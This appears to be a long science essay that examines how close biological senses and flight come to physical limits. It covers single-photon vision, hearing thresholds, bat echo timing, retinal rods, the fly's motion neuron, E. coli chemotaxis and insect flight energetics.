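We should expect a small effect. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the single photons triggered a signal in a rod. Even a perfect observer would have to guess on the other 94% of trials, and so would answer correctly on about 53% of all trials.

The published percentages imply that subjects gave about 250 confident answers and got about 150 of them right, compared with 125 expected from guessing. The other 2,170 or so answers were correct only 50.6% of the time. This pattern is reasonable if subjects felt confident mainly when a rod had responded. A 60% success rate on the confident trials would require a real signal in about 50 of them, out of roughly 145 such signals in the whole experiment. Subjects rated their confidence before receiving feedback, so they could not have raised it after learning that they were right.

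One group of critics objected that the statistical methods were unsuitable, some results contradicted others, and the experiment had too little statistical power. The last objection is clearly right about the overall score. If the true success rate was 51.6%, an experiment of this size had slightly less than an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. About 6,000 single-photon trials would have raised that chance to 80%. No subject's results were significant alone, so the experimenters had to pool the data.

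The single-photon trials can also be compared with those in which the camera registered no photon. Subjects should have been guessing in nearly all of the no-photon trials, and they scored 50.5%. Their single-photon score was 1.1 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with 50%. The difference is clearer among confident answers, of which 60% were correct in the single-photon trials and 50.7% in the no-photon trials.

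Subjects did better when another photon had arrived within the previous ten seconds, scoring 56%, compared with 51% at other times. Tinsley and colleagues suggest that a photon makes the visual system more sensitive for a few seconds. That might be true, but nobody had predicted such a slow effect, and it deserves a separate test before anyone relies on it.

The same critics had also relied on an estimate of the highest accuracy a subject could reach. They later agreed that this estimate was too uncertain to challenge the study's basic conclusions, and called the experiment the best evidence so far for single-photon vision. A few months after the result, *Seeing single photons* (Holmes, 2016) still described the question as close to being answered. That seems fair, because the confident answers are good evidence that single photons can influence a choice, but a larger replication would be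 much more convincing.

The experiment also doesn't show that people normally see single photons, because the same three subjects had an ordinary threshold of about 73 photons at the cornea, much like everyone else. It doesn't show how efficiently the brain uses the rods' signals either. Subjects gave about 39 more correct answers than guessing would produce, and perfect use of those signals would have produced about 73 more than guessing. The statistical error on the 39 is about 25, so the brain might have used anywhere from a fifth of the available signals to nearly all of them.

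### The faintest sounds

People hear best at frequencies of about 1,000 to 4,000 hertz, where they can just detect a pressure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ newtons per square metre. Bergevin and colleagues convert this into energy as follows:

1. The square of the pressure, divided by the acoustic impedance of air (about 400 in standard units), gives an intensity of 10⁻¹² watts per square metre.
2. An eardrum has an area of about half a square centimetre, so it receives 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts.
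3. If the ear adds up sound for 0.2 seconds, the total is 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or some 2,000 kT.

Hecht's threshold flashes carried between 2.1 and 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at the cornea, so the ear and the eye need similar amounts of energy. This similarity is weak evidence of how close either is to a limit. Light arrives in packets of about 93 kT, and thermal fluctuations are rarely that large, whereas the ear has to separate a smooth vibration from thermal jitter. An ideal detector that knew what tone to expect would need only a few kT. By that standard the ear, which needs 2,000 kT, wastes most of the energy that strikes the eardrum. But the sound loses energy on its way to the hair cells and spreads over many of them, so the ear's threshold is a poor measure of how good the cells are.

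Comparisons of movement are no easier. The human eardrum moves by about 10⁻¹² metres at the threshold of hearing, a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Thermal motion shakes a hair bundle by about 10⁻⁹ metres. These figures describe different structures, so their ratio doesn't show that we hear movements a thousand times smaller than the thermal noise. The basilar membrane, which carries the hair cells, moves about a hundred times as far as the eardrum. Its threshold motion of 0.1 nanometres is still roughly 12 to 40 times smaller than the jitter of a bundle, depending on the estimate of the jitter.

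Some estimates of movement at the threshold are extrapolations from louder sounds. In gerbils, a bone attached to the eardrum moves about 1 nanometre at 80 decibels. Scaling down in proportion gives about 10⁻¹³ metres at the animal's threshold, a tenth of the human value. Bergevin and colleagues doubt this scaling, because an ear that amplifies faint sounds more than loud ones would not move in proportion.

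The measurements of jitter have their own problems. Experimenters isolated the bundles of the turtle and bullfrog cells from the structures above them, which can change a bundle's motion considerably. A model of the mammalian cochlea gives a jitter of 1.2 to 2.7 nanometres, less than the 3 to 4 measured in those cells. Bialek's well-known version of the argument also treats the bundle as free-standing and passive, although a living bundle is neither. Partly for these reasons, Bergevin and colleagues call the claim of hearing below the thermal noise floor "unclear".

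Some researchers have proposed that the jitter helps the ear detect faint sounds. If a channel opens only when the bundle moves by 3 units, a sound that moves it by 1 would never open the channel without jitter. With jitter, the total movement sometimes reaches 3 units, and does so more often when the sound pushes the bundle in the direction that opens the channel. Researchers do not agree on whether real ears benefit from this.

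### Does amplification lower the threshold?

Ears use metabolic energy to amplify sound, and many emit faint sounds as a by-product. These emissions tend to occur at the frequencies where the listener's threshold is lowest, which suggests that amplification helps people hear faint sounds. People who lose their outer hair cells, which drive the amplification in mammals, are also much worse at hearing faint sounds.

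An amplifier can make a sensor more responsive without reducing the smallest signal it can detect. Song, Lee and Ahn demonstrated this in *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles* (2015) with an artificial hair bundle. They placed a flexible strip containing a copper loop in a magnetic field, tracked its motion with a laser, and used an electronic circuit to push it to counteract friction. As they increased this feedback to just below the point where the strip would oscillate by itself, it responded more strongly and became more selective for one frequency. But its random motion also grew, so the signal-to-noise ratio and the smallest detectable force hardly changed.

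This result makes sense because heat and sound both push on the strip itself, so the amplifier enlarges both. A real ear also has noise in later stages, such as the synapses between hair cells and nerves. If a sound moves a bundle by 1 unit, heat moves it by 2, and later stages add noise equivalent to 10, the ratio of signal to noise is 1/√(4 + 100), or about 0.10, because independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Amplifying the bundle's motion tenfold before the later noise enters raises the ratio to 10/√(400 + 100), or about 0.45. However strong the amplifier, the ratio can't exceed 0.5, the original ratio of sound to heat.

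Song and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the evidence from living ears. Amplification may lower the threshold of hearing by overcoming noise in later stages, but their experiment gives no reason to think it can overcome thermal noise in the bundle. The artificial bundle was also very stable, and the experimenters averaged its motion for 30 seconds or more, which are advantages that a frog or a person lacks.

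### Bats and nanoseconds

Bats judge distance by the delay between a call and its echo. James Simmons and colleagues trained bats to stand at the base of a Y-shaped platform with a loudspeaker on each arm. Microphones picked up each bat's calls, and the loudspeakers played them back after a short delay, like echoes from a target. The delay stayed fixed on one side and alternated between two slightly different values on the other. Each bat had to step towards the alternating side.

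In early experiments, the bats could detect differences of about 1 microsecond (a millionth of a second) in an echo's arrival time, but they did worse with a larger difference of about 35 microseconds. According to Bialek, this makes sense if the bats compare the detailed waveforms of call and echo. The calls have most of their power at frequencies near 29,000 hertz, so one cycle lasts about 35 microseconds. An echo that arrives one cycle late therefore closely resembles one that arrives on time.

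But a bat that used the whole waveform ought to do much better than 1 microsecond. Noise with a hundredth of the signal's amplitude shifts the apparent timing of a wave by about a hundredth of the cycle length divided by 2π, which is about 56 nanoseconds for a 35-microsecond cycle. Detailed calculations for an ideal observer, using the actual noise level, also gave tens of nanoseconds. Bialek's impression is that other researchers found this so absurd that they took it as a reason to reject the waveform theory.

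Simmons's group then tested delays in that range. The bats reliably detected differences of about 10 to 50 nanoseconds, and when the experimenters added noise, the bats' performance worsened as an ideal observer's would. If these results are right, they are among the most impressive cases of near-ideal performance in biology, because detecting such small differences takes much more processing than counting photons.

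Critics have good reason to be cautious about this result. Sound travels about 3.4 micrometres in 10 nanoseconds. Because the sound travels out and back, a bat could cancel or imitate such a delay by moving its head less than 2 micrometres. A head drifting at only a millimetre per second would move 50 micrometres in the twentieth of a second between two calls. To detect the delay, the bat would have to keep extraordinarily still or somehow average out its own movements.

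Bergevin and colleagues report that auditory nerves can follow individual cycles of a sound up to several thousand hertz, or about 10,000 hertz in barn owls. It is hard to see how a bat's brain could obtain the detailed waveform of a 29,000-hertz call, which the theory seems to require. Equipment that changes a delay by a few nanoseconds may also slightly change the loudness or spectrum of the echo, and a bat that noticed this could choose the correct side without measuring time. Performance that tracks the ideal observer as noise increases is evidence for the timing explanation, but noise would mask other cues as well. The microsecond result is much easier to accept, but it falls well short of the ideal.

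### Why a threshold cannot locate a loss

A threshold depends on every stage between the stimulus and the answer. If a person reliably detects a flash, every stage must be quiet and efficient enough to allow it. This let Hecht's group learn about single rods from people's answers. But when a person does worse than the ideal observer, the loss could be at any stage.

*Photon detection near the absolute threshold of vision*, a lecture on these experiments, fits the same answers from Teich's study with two very different models of the eye. The first four rows of the table follow from the fitted values, and the rest are predictions from the Poisson formula.

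| | Low-noise eye | High-noise eye |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photons at the cornea that count | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Average dark signals per trial | 4.3 | 32 |
| Signals needed for a strict "yes" | 10 | 45 |
| Signals needed for a less strict "yes" | 8 | 40 |
| False alarms, strict | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| False alarms, less strict | 7% | 8.5% |
| Photons at the cornea to see half of flashes, strict | 110 | 113 |
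| Photons at the cornea to see half of flashes, less strict | 69 | 70 |

The two fitted eyes would give almost identical answers in an experiment, but their noise could come from different places. In the low-noise eye, false signals in the rods could account for all the noise, and the rest of the visual system could be nearly noiseless. The high-noise eye has about 0.06 dark signals per rod per second, several times more than rods produce, so most of its noise must arise later.

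More trials of the same kind would do little to separate them. Tests of reasoning would have the same difficulty, because a score below the ideal would not show whether the person had misread the problem, forgotten part of it or combined the evidence badly.

To find where a loss occurs, experimenters have to change one stage and see whether the threshold moves, or record from the stages directly. The first approach is possible in cold-blooded animals such as toads, because cooling a toad should reduce dark noise, the false signals that heat causes in its rods. Bialek describes an experiment in which toads struck with their tongues at dimly lit, worm-like targets. Colder toads could detect fainter targets, and the improvement matched the fall in noise that other researchers had measured in toad rods. Cooling also affects the rest of a toad's nervous system, so the improvement alone would not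 prove that the rods were responsible. The match between the size of the improvement and the fall in noise is much stronger evidence that the rods' dark noise sets the limit, at least in toads.

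## Recordings from rods, a fly's motion neuron and bacteria

Recording from single cells shows directly which stage of a sense loses information. The rod is the first stage of vision. Electrodes usually measure the voltage across a cell's membrane, but neighbouring rods in toads are electrically connected, so one rod's response spreads as a small voltage over many cells. To isolate one rod's response, Denis Baylor and colleagues sucked the rod's light-sensitive end into a glass pipette and measured the current through its membrane.

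In the dark, current flows steadily into the rod through open channels. A photon changes the shape of one molecule of the pigment rhodopsin, which then activates many copies of a second protein. These switch on an enzyme that destroys the small molecules holding the channels open, so channels close and the current falls. In the toad experiments, reported in *Responses of retinal rods to single photons* (1979), responses to identical dim flashes fell into two groups, near zero and near 1 picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere). The share of flashes that produced a response rose with brightness as expected if single photons caused the responses.

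Bialek gives the background noise as about 0.1 picoamperes. A cut-off at 0.5 picoamperes would therefore lie five standard deviations from both groups, and if the noise follows a bell curve, fewer than one reading in a million would be wrong. Monkey rods give signals of similar size. In *The photocurrent, noise and spectral sensitivity of rods of the monkey* (1984), the largest responses reached 34 picoamperes, and 20 to 50 activated rhodopsin molecules produced half a rod's maximum response. Given the shape of the response curve, that implies roughly 0.5 to 1.2 picoamperes per photon.

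*Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) describes rods as nearly perfect photon counters. This is true for photons that activate rhodopsin, but many photons that enter a rod do not. The rod dimensions and pigment properties used for human eyes in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) imply that a rod absorbs about 84% of the light passing along it. Only 67% of absorbed photons activate a molecule, so a human rod registers about 56% of the photons that enter it.

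### The stability of rhodopsin

Rhodopsin consists of a small pigment molecule, retinal, inside a large protein. The protein keeps false signals down to one or two per rod per minute. According to Bialek, retinal alone changes shape spontaneously about once a year, a thousand times as often as rhodopsin does. Without the protein, each rod would produce about 30 false signals per second, and dim light would be invisible.

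The protein also speeds up the reaction to light. Retinal alone takes about a billionth of a second to change shape after absorbing a photon, which is slow enough that it often re-emits the light as fluorescence. In rhodopsin the change takes tens of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), and fluorescence occurs only about once per 100,000 photons. The energy needed to change shape is almost the same with and without the protein, so an increase in that energy does not explain how the protein prevents false signals. In 2002 Bialek doubted that anyone knew the right explanation.

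Experiments with mice confirm that the false signals come from rhodopsin. Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, compared rods with normal and halved amounts of the pigment. They counted 68 false events in 5,052 seconds of recording from the normal rods, or one every 74 seconds, and 39 in 5,965 seconds from the rods with half the pigment, or one every 153 seconds. Halving the pigment therefore cut the rate by a factor of 2.1, although with so few events the true factor could be from about 1.4 to 3. They traced a second kind of noise, a continuous flicker in the current, to the enzyme that closes the channels. Later cells can filter out much of the flicker because it is small, but they can't filter out the false events this way.

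More pigment therefore has a cost. It catches more light but produces more false events, and Bialek asks as an exercise how much of the light a rod should absorb. Let *x* measure the amount of pigment in the light's path. The share absorbed is 1 − e^(−*x*), and the random variation in false events grows as √*x*, so the best rod maximises

(1 − e^(−*x*)) / √*x*.

The ratio is highest at *x* ≈ 1.26, where the rod absorbs 72% of the light. The figures Kilpeläinen and colleagues use imply that human rods absorb 84% and macaque rods 67%, and both give a ratio within 3% of the maximum. This is only weak evidence that selection tuned the amount of pigment, because any absorption from about 52% to 87% would come within 5% of the maximum. But it shows that a rod can let a quarter of the light escape and still be about as sensitive as its pigment allows.

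### What the retina discards

A rod's signal passes through several types of cell before it reaches a ganglion cell, whose long fibre carries it to the brain. ON ganglion cells fire more when light increases, and OFF ganglion cells fire less. Each ganglion cell pools signals from thousands of rods. If 1,000 toad rods each had 0.1 picoamperes of independent noise, their summed current would fluctuate by about 3.2 picoamperes and hide the 1-picoampere response to a single photon.

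The retina avoids this by applying a threshold before it pools the signals. The connection between a rod and the next cell blocks small signals, which removes most of the flicker. Single-photon responses vary in size, so the threshold also blocks the weaker ones. Takeshita and colleagues cite an estimate that it blocks about half of all single-photon responses in mice and somewhat fewer in primates.

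Signals bound for ON cells must pass another threshold, which lets them through only if two or more arrive close together from a pool of about 1,000 rods. It removes up to 90% of the single-photon responses and false events that reach it. If a pool averages 0.1 false events in the time over which it adds up signals, at least one event would occur 9.5% of the time, but two or more only 0.5% of the time. If a flash adds three signals on average, requiring two reduces the chance of a response from 95% to 82%. The threshold cuts false alarms twentyfold and loses relatively few real flashes of that brightness, but it makes a lone photon almost invisible.

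These figures are invented, but a model based on primate recordings gives a similar result. The threshold cuts the false-alarm rate more than thirtyfold, but it also delays the signal and raises the flash brightness needed for 75% correct answers by about 40%. OFF cells have no such threshold. They fire about 20 times a second in the dark and pause in proportion to the number of photons.

### Detecting one flash and comparing two

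Kilpeläinen and colleagues tested whether these thresholds affect what people see. They recorded from 54 ON and 11 OFF cells in macaque retinas and showed similar flashes to five people aged 19 to 29. Each person spent half an hour in darkness before the trials, which had two intervals each. In the detection task, only one interval contained a flash. In the discrimination task, both intervals contained flashes and the person chose the brighter one.

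For a perfect photon counter, detecting a flash is easier than telling two flashes apart. It makes detection errors only when the flash happens to deliver no photons and it has to guess, so with an average of M photons it is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−M), which reaches 75% when M is about 0.7. To be told apart with the same accuracy from a flash that averages ten photons, a brighter flash must average about 3.3 more, because photon counts vary more for brighter flashes.

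A threshold can reverse the order, so that a person needs a smaller increase to tell two dim flashes apart than to tell a flash from darkness. For example, if the visual system ignores fewer than six signals and false events supply two on average, a flash of four photons only raises the total to the threshold, but every additional photon helps.

All five people showed this reversal, as did the ON cells on average. The OFF cells behaved more like a photon counter and found detection easier. ON cells came close to the theoretical limit when discriminating between flashes, and so did the people on average. For detection, the ON cells needed 6.7 activated rhodopsin molecules to be right 75% of the time and the OFF cells needed 4.9, or about ten and seven times as many as the perfect counter. (Takeshita and colleagues give about 3 and 2, partly because they assume that each ganglion cell pools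 4,000 rods rather than 6,880.)

The perfect counter in this comparison has no false events, but rods do, which explains some of the gap. An average of two false events would raise the counter's detection threshold from 0.7 to about 1.6 photons. The average is unlikely to be much higher, because more false events would also have impaired discrimination between dim flashes, which the ON cells did so well. Most of the shortfall in detection probably arises after the rods.

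Some of it also seems to arise after the retina. The reversal peaked at brighter flashes in people than in the ON cells. In the model, adding a second threshold in the brain explained this difference, but pooling signals from more cells did not. The comparison is between isolated macaque retinas and living people, so it can't show where in the brain this threshold is. Experiments in mice give more direct evidence that the brain leaves useful information unused. When researchers genetically altered the sensitivity of the ON pathway, the animals' ability to detect dim light tracked the sensitivity of their ON cells, even when the OFF cells carried a more sensitive signal.

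These results weaken the claim that vision as a whole works at the physical limit. People come close to the limit when they compare two dim flashes, but they are far from it when they try to see the faintest possible flash, the task that made human night vision famous. Kilpeläinen and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured accurate comparison over the perception of lone photons. That is plausible, since an animal at night has more use for faint contrasts than for isolated photons, but they did not measure how much either ability helps an animal survive.

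They also doubt the evidence from Tinsley and colleagues that people can see single photons. In a follow-up experiment with more trials, still in progress in 2024, people did no better than chance with single photons, which lowers the odds that the earlier effect was real. However, the thresholds do not quite rule out seeing single photons, because a lone photon could still get through if a false event coincided with it.

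### The fly's motion neuron

Detecting motion requires more computation than detecting light. When one receptor in a fly's eye detects more light, either something has moved or the lighting has changed, and the fly can distinguish the two only by comparing that receptor with others. Large flies have about 5,000 lenses in each eye and about 100 brain cells per lens to process the image. One of the cells that receive the results, H1, responds to horizontal motion. H1 looks the same in every fly, so experimenters can find it in each animal and compare the recordings.

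Bialek estimates how small a movement the fly could possibly detect as follows:

1. The lens blurs the image over an angle φ₀, about 1° in a fly. If a pattern with contrast C moves by a small angle δθ, the contrast at one receptor changes by about C × δθ/φ₀.
2. A receptor that catches R photons per second for a time τ counts about Rτ photons. The count varies by the square root of this number, which makes the noise in contrast 1/√(Rτ).
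3. Dividing the change by the noise and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio for one receptor. If the noise is independent between receptors, the ratios for N receptors add up.

The result is

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ N × (δθ/φ₀)² × C² × Rτ.

Suppose the contrast is 20% and each receptor counts 100 photons in the time available. A single receptor reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 when the pattern moves by 0.5°. A hundred receptors together reach it at 0.05°, a twentieth of the width of the blur. These inputs are made up, but 0.05° is also the limit Bialek gives for reasonable laboratory conditions.

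Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck measured the real cell by recording H1's electrical pulses while showing flies sudden movements of two slightly different sizes. The analysis used only pulses from about the first 30 milliseconds, because flies in flight turn in response to motion about that quickly. By calculation, an observer who saw only these few pulses would reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 when the movements differed by 0.12°. Each pulse added nearly independent information, and one or two were enough to distinguish movements much smaller than the spacing between receptors. When the pattern moved continuously, researchers could also reconstruct its speed from H1's pulses, with precision within a factor of two of the limit.

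Bialek also describes 0.12° as within a factor of two of 0.05°, though the ratio is 2.4. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the square of the angle, so for the same small movement H1's is about 17% of the best possible.

Nobody knows what the fly needs this precision for. Bialek admits that it is hard to name a behaviour that plausibly requires it, or one in which anyone has demonstrated it. Flies do use vision to stabilise their flight, and killing individual motion-sensitive cells in this part of the brain disrupts their turning responses. But a fly could in principle steer by knowing only whether the scene was moving left or right. Selection may have favoured precise motion estimates for a reason that researchers haven't found, or the precision may be a by-product of another need, such as responding quickly in poor light. The recordings measure how much information is available in H1,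 but they don't show how much of it the fly uses.

### How much *E. coli* learns about a gradient

Bacteria used to be a standard example of sensing at the physical limit, and Bialek's 2002 lectures included them. *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and tumbles that point it in a new direction. If the concentration of food rises during a run, the cell tends to run longer. Berg and Purcell had inferred from the length of these runs that bacteria sense almost as well as physics allows.

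Henry Mattingly and colleagues were the first to measure how much information a real bacterium has about its surroundings, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, which Nature Physics published as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026). They asked how well two imaginary observers could infer the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration is changing, which is the quantity that matters for climbing a chemical gradient. The first observer sees every molecule arrive at the cell's receptors, so its information is the physical limit. The second sees only the activity of an enzyme inside the cell that passes the receptors' signals on towards the motors, and the cell can't steer with more information than this observer has.

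To measure the enzyme's activity, the researchers attached fluorescent labels to two proteins whose interaction depends on it. They held cells still in a tiny flow chamber, raised and lowered the concentration of aspartate (an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*) in small steps, and recorded the responses. They also measured how much the activity fluctuated at constant concentration, and tracked other cells as they swam.

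In shallow gradients the enzyme's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the information in the molecule arrivals, mainly because the activity drifts by itself over about ten seconds. This drift adds much more noise than the random arrival of molecules does. The share rose to about 10% in a gradient several times steeper. The cells counted no better there, but perfect counting adds less when the signal is that strong. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that even the best 5% of cells are only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell.

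*E. coli* packs its receptors densely together, which also suggests that catching enough molecules is not its main problem. If it were, the cell would do best to spread its receptors evenly over its surface.

A bacterium can climb a gradient even if it often misjudges the direction during a single run, because small advantages add up over many runs. If 51% of equal steps go up the gradient and 49% go down, the cell will on average be 200 steps farther up after 10,000. Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that the cell must judge the direction correctly within a single run. In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, cells climbed gradients when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 36 times lower than Berg and Purcell's condition requires.

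A similar correction applies to the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii*. An earlier study put it within a factor of about six of the limit, but assumed that the cell starts a new measurement every 0.1 seconds. The signal lasts about 0.45 seconds, and a perfect observer could average over that whole time. Precision improves so quickly with averaging time that the longer window moves the limit about 90 times further away.

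### Why the loss costs less in speed

The information loss sounds worse than its effect on swimming. When the signal is weak, the speed at which a cell can climb is proportional to how closely its internal estimate follows the true change in concentration, while the information it has is proportional to the square of that correlation. The theory therefore predicts that

speed of real cell / speed of ideal cell = √(information in real cell / information in ideal cell).

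A cell with 1.4% of the information should climb about eight times more slowly than an ideal cell, and one with 10% about three times more slowly. Simulations by Mattingly and colleagues agreed well with this formula. Endres's (2026) commentary on the work, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, describes the ideal cell's advantage as a few-fold, which fits the steeper gradients better than the shallow ones.

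Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that swimming in runs and tumbles protects bacteria from noise. After a tumble, every direction is about equally likely. Noise in the cell's sensing lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. An amoeba that chooses its direction by comparing concentrations across its body lacks this protection, because an error sends it the wrong way. Measurements fit this contrast. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* follows gradients better when the signal-to-noise ratio is higher, while the speed at which *E. coli* climbs gradients hardly changes over wide ranges of concentration.

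This explains how a noisy bacterium can climb at all, but not why it couldn't climb faster. The cancellation holds if the cell responds to a given signal with the same strength however noisy its sensing is. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly and would then climb faster. The steady speed across concentrations doesn't show robustness either, because internal noise would produce the same pattern if it outweighed the noise from molecule arrivals. Endres acknowledges that internal noise could explain the steady speed but prefers robustness as the explanation.

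It is also unclear why bacteria evolved to leave so much information unused. A cell must sense many chemicals over a huge range of concentrations, and the dense receptor arrays that amplify weak signals may add noise. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) reports that these arrays balance strong amplification against a fast response, so the unused information would reflect a trade-off rather than a failure to optimise. Better sensing may use too much energy, or bacteria may gain more from staying near food than from reaching it quickly. Endres's first commentary adds that noise may sometimes produce very long runs, which would help cells explore patchy surroundings. Mattingly and colleagues suggest looking for individual cells or mutants that come close to the limit. If any exist, *E. coli* can build a better sensor, and drawbacks or competing needs must explain why most cells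 don't have one.

### Good parts in imperfect systems

The figures for the fly and the bacterium look further apart than they are, partly because they measure different things. H1's shortfall of 2.4 times is in precision, while *E. coli*'s shortfall of about 70 times in shallow gradients is in information. Measured by precision, *E. coli* falls short by a factor of about eight, which is three or four times worse than H1, though the tasks are too different for an exact ranking.

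The cells also sit at different stages of their systems. Losses accumulate from one stage to the next, and later stages cannot recover information that earlier ones have destroyed. If five successive stages each lost 20% of the signals at random, only 33% would get through. A rod can therefore be close to its limit even when the eye as a whole is far from its own. H1's precision depends on every stage before it, so it is stronger evidence about the fly's visual system, but it does not show how much is lost between H1 and the wings.

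For the same reason, a neuron in the human brain that worked at its physical limit would be only weak evidence that human reasoning is near a limit. Poor reasoning would not show that the neurons were poor, either. In the eye, the thresholds that hide lone photons depend on excellent rods, whose single-photon responses stand out clearly from the flicker. Otherwise, a threshold that removed the noise would also remove nearly all of the signal.

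## Energy measurements of insect flight

Energy measurements only partly support the common claim that insects fly about as efficiently as physics allows. To hover, an insect turns food into muscle work, muscle work into wing motion, and wing motion into lift, and it loses energy at every step. Some insects' wing motion seems to require close to the least energy of any motion available to them, but their muscles turn most of the food energy into heat.

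### What a hovering bumblebee spends

In *Energetics of free and tethered flight in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris, Linnaeus 1758)*, Senior, Tickle and colleagues (2025) flew bees in a sealed wind tunnel that held about 5 litres of air. They measured the rise in carbon dioxide from the bees' breathing and calculated the energy used, at about 21 joules per millilitre. They counted only time in the air, which averaged 24 seconds per flight.

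Hovering bees used an average of 559 watts per kilogram of body mass, with individuals ranging from about 370 to 850. For a bee of 188 milligrams, the average is about a tenth of a watt. Slow forward flight took less power, and the curve the researchers fitted to their data has a minimum of about 400 watts per kilogram at 1.9 metres per second.

Senior and colleagues calculated efficiency by dividing the mechanical power of flight by this metabolic power. Efficiency was 7.3% to 14.7% across all speeds and 8.1% to 9.5% for hovering, which implies that a hovering bee's muscles deliver about 45 to 53 watts per kilogram.

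The mechanical power came from two earlier models, one based on the wing movements of bumblebees and one that simulated the airflow around the wings. The efficiency is therefore the modelled mechanical power of some bees divided by the measured metabolic rate of others. That rate is higher than earlier measurements of hovering, which were 410 to 435 watts per kilogram. With those earlier figures, the same mechanical power would give an efficiency of about 10% to 13%. With either set of figures, more than 85% of the food energy does not reach the wings.

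### The least power that hovering requires

A hovering animal stays up by pushing air down. Momentum theory, which engineers also use for helicopters, gives the least power this can take:

1. Suppose the wings sweep an area A and air of density ρ passes through it at speed *v*. The mass of air that passes each second is ρA*v*.
2. The air keeps accelerating and reaches a speed of 2*v* well below the wings. The upward force is the mass per second times this final speed, or 2ρA*v*². It has to equal the animal's weight W, so *v* = √(W/2ρA).
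3. The power is the force times the speed of the air through the swept area, W*v*.

The result is

P = W√(W/2ρA).

A 188-milligram bee weighs 1.84 millinewtons. If its wings span 25 millimetres and sweep a full disc, the disc's area *A* is 4.9 square centimetres. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so *v* is 1.25 metres per second and *P* is 2.3 milliwatts, or about 12 watts per kilogram of bee. This is roughly a quarter of the estimated mechanical power and 2% of the metabolic power.

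The calculation underestimates the power needed to hover. Real wings don't sweep a full disc. If each wing swept 120°, the pair would cover two thirds of the disc and the minimum would rise to 15 watts per kilogram. The theory also assumes a smooth, even flow and ignores the drag on the wings, which is considerable for small wings because air is relatively viscous at that scale. The least power for a real wing of this size must lie between 12 watts per kilogram and the 45 or so that bees seem to need.

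A tiny rotor would probably be no better than flapping wings. *Phenomenology and scaling of optimal flapping wing kinematics* (Gehrke and Mulleners, 2020) reports that flapping generally works better than rotating at the scale of insects and hummingbirds. For the smallest and slowest wings, flapping gives about twice as much lift as rotating for the same power.

The formula also takes the bee's weight and wingspan as given, just as the input limit for an eye does with the width of the pupil. Doubling the wingspan without adding weight would halve the minimum power, and ever larger wings would bring it close to zero. Hovering therefore has a minimum power only for a body of a given weight and wingspan.

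### Losses in the muscle

A hovering bumblebee's muscles convert 8 or 9 of every 100 joules of food energy into work. About 8 joules go into moving the air, although by momentum theory about 2 would be enough to hover. The largest loss therefore occurs in the muscles, as they convert food energy into work.

Some of that energy keeps the rest of the bee alive, but the muscle itself accounts for most of the loss. Senior and colleagues cite direct measurements of a beetle's flight muscle, which turned 14% to 16% of the energy it used into work. *Evolution of Flight Muscle Contractility and Energetic Efficiency* (Cao and Jin, 2020) gives 13% to 23% for the flight muscles of small birds. It gives only 2% to 3% for fruit flies, but that figure covers the whole animal.

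Physics does not require losses this large. Muscle isn't a heat engine, so the efficiency limit on heat engines does not apply to it. A slow enough chemical process could in principle turn nearly all of its available energy into work.

Flight muscle has to be fast, and many insects save energy at high speed in an unusual way. In ordinary muscle, each contraction begins with a release of calcium and ends when molecular pumps remove it. Cao and Jin report that this pumping can use about 30% of a muscle cell's energy supply. Flies, bees and many other insects keep the calcium at a steady level instead. They have two sets of flight muscles at right angles, and when one set contracts it stretches the other, which triggers the next contraction. This saves pumping energy and allows more than 100 wingbeats a second.

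Selection has therefore improved insect muscle in at least one important way, though its efficiency is still low. It is hard to say how much better protein muscle could do at such speeds. Cells can build more efficient muscle, as the higher figures for birds show, but birds are larger and most beat their wings more slowly.

A study of birds shows how much the power the muscles use can differ from the power the wings deliver to the air. Macías-Torres, Friman and colleagues (2026), in *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*, measured both metabolic and mechanical power in the same six swallows. They measured metabolic power by injecting the birds with a harmless form of labelled carbon and tracking how quickly it disappeared. For mechanical power, they used a laser to light fine droplets in the air behind the birds and calculated how much energy the wings had added to the air.

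The swallows converted at most about 7% of their metabolic power into mechanical power, whereas thrush nightingales in the same wind tunnel had reached 15%. The swallows needed about 20% less mechanical power per unit of weight than the nightingales, but used about 70% more metabolic power. Someone who studied only the air behind the wings would therefore have wrongly concluded that the swallows used less energy for their weight.

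Macías-Torres and colleagues suggest that swallows, which hunt on the wing, gain more from moderate efficiency at many speeds than from high efficiency at one. The swallows' efficiency varied little with speed, but a comparison of two species can't show why. Their true efficiency may be below 7%, because the researchers measured mechanical power only during active wingbeats, while the metabolic measurement included the pauses between them.

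### Springs and the cheapest wingbeat

A wing stops and reverses twice in every beat. As it slows, some of its kinetic energy does useful work against drag, and the rest turns into heat unless something elastic stores it. Suppose a wing has 10 units of energy in the middle of a stroke and drag absorbs 6 as it slows. A perfect spring would return the other 4 to the wing for the next stroke, but without a spring the insect loses them. Insects have springy material in the thorax and at the base of the wings, but researchers disagree about how much energy it returns.

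In the models, perfect springs would reduce the work a bumblebee's muscles have to do by about 13%. This lowers the bee's calculated efficiency from about 9% to about 8%, because the muscles would do less work from the same amount of food.

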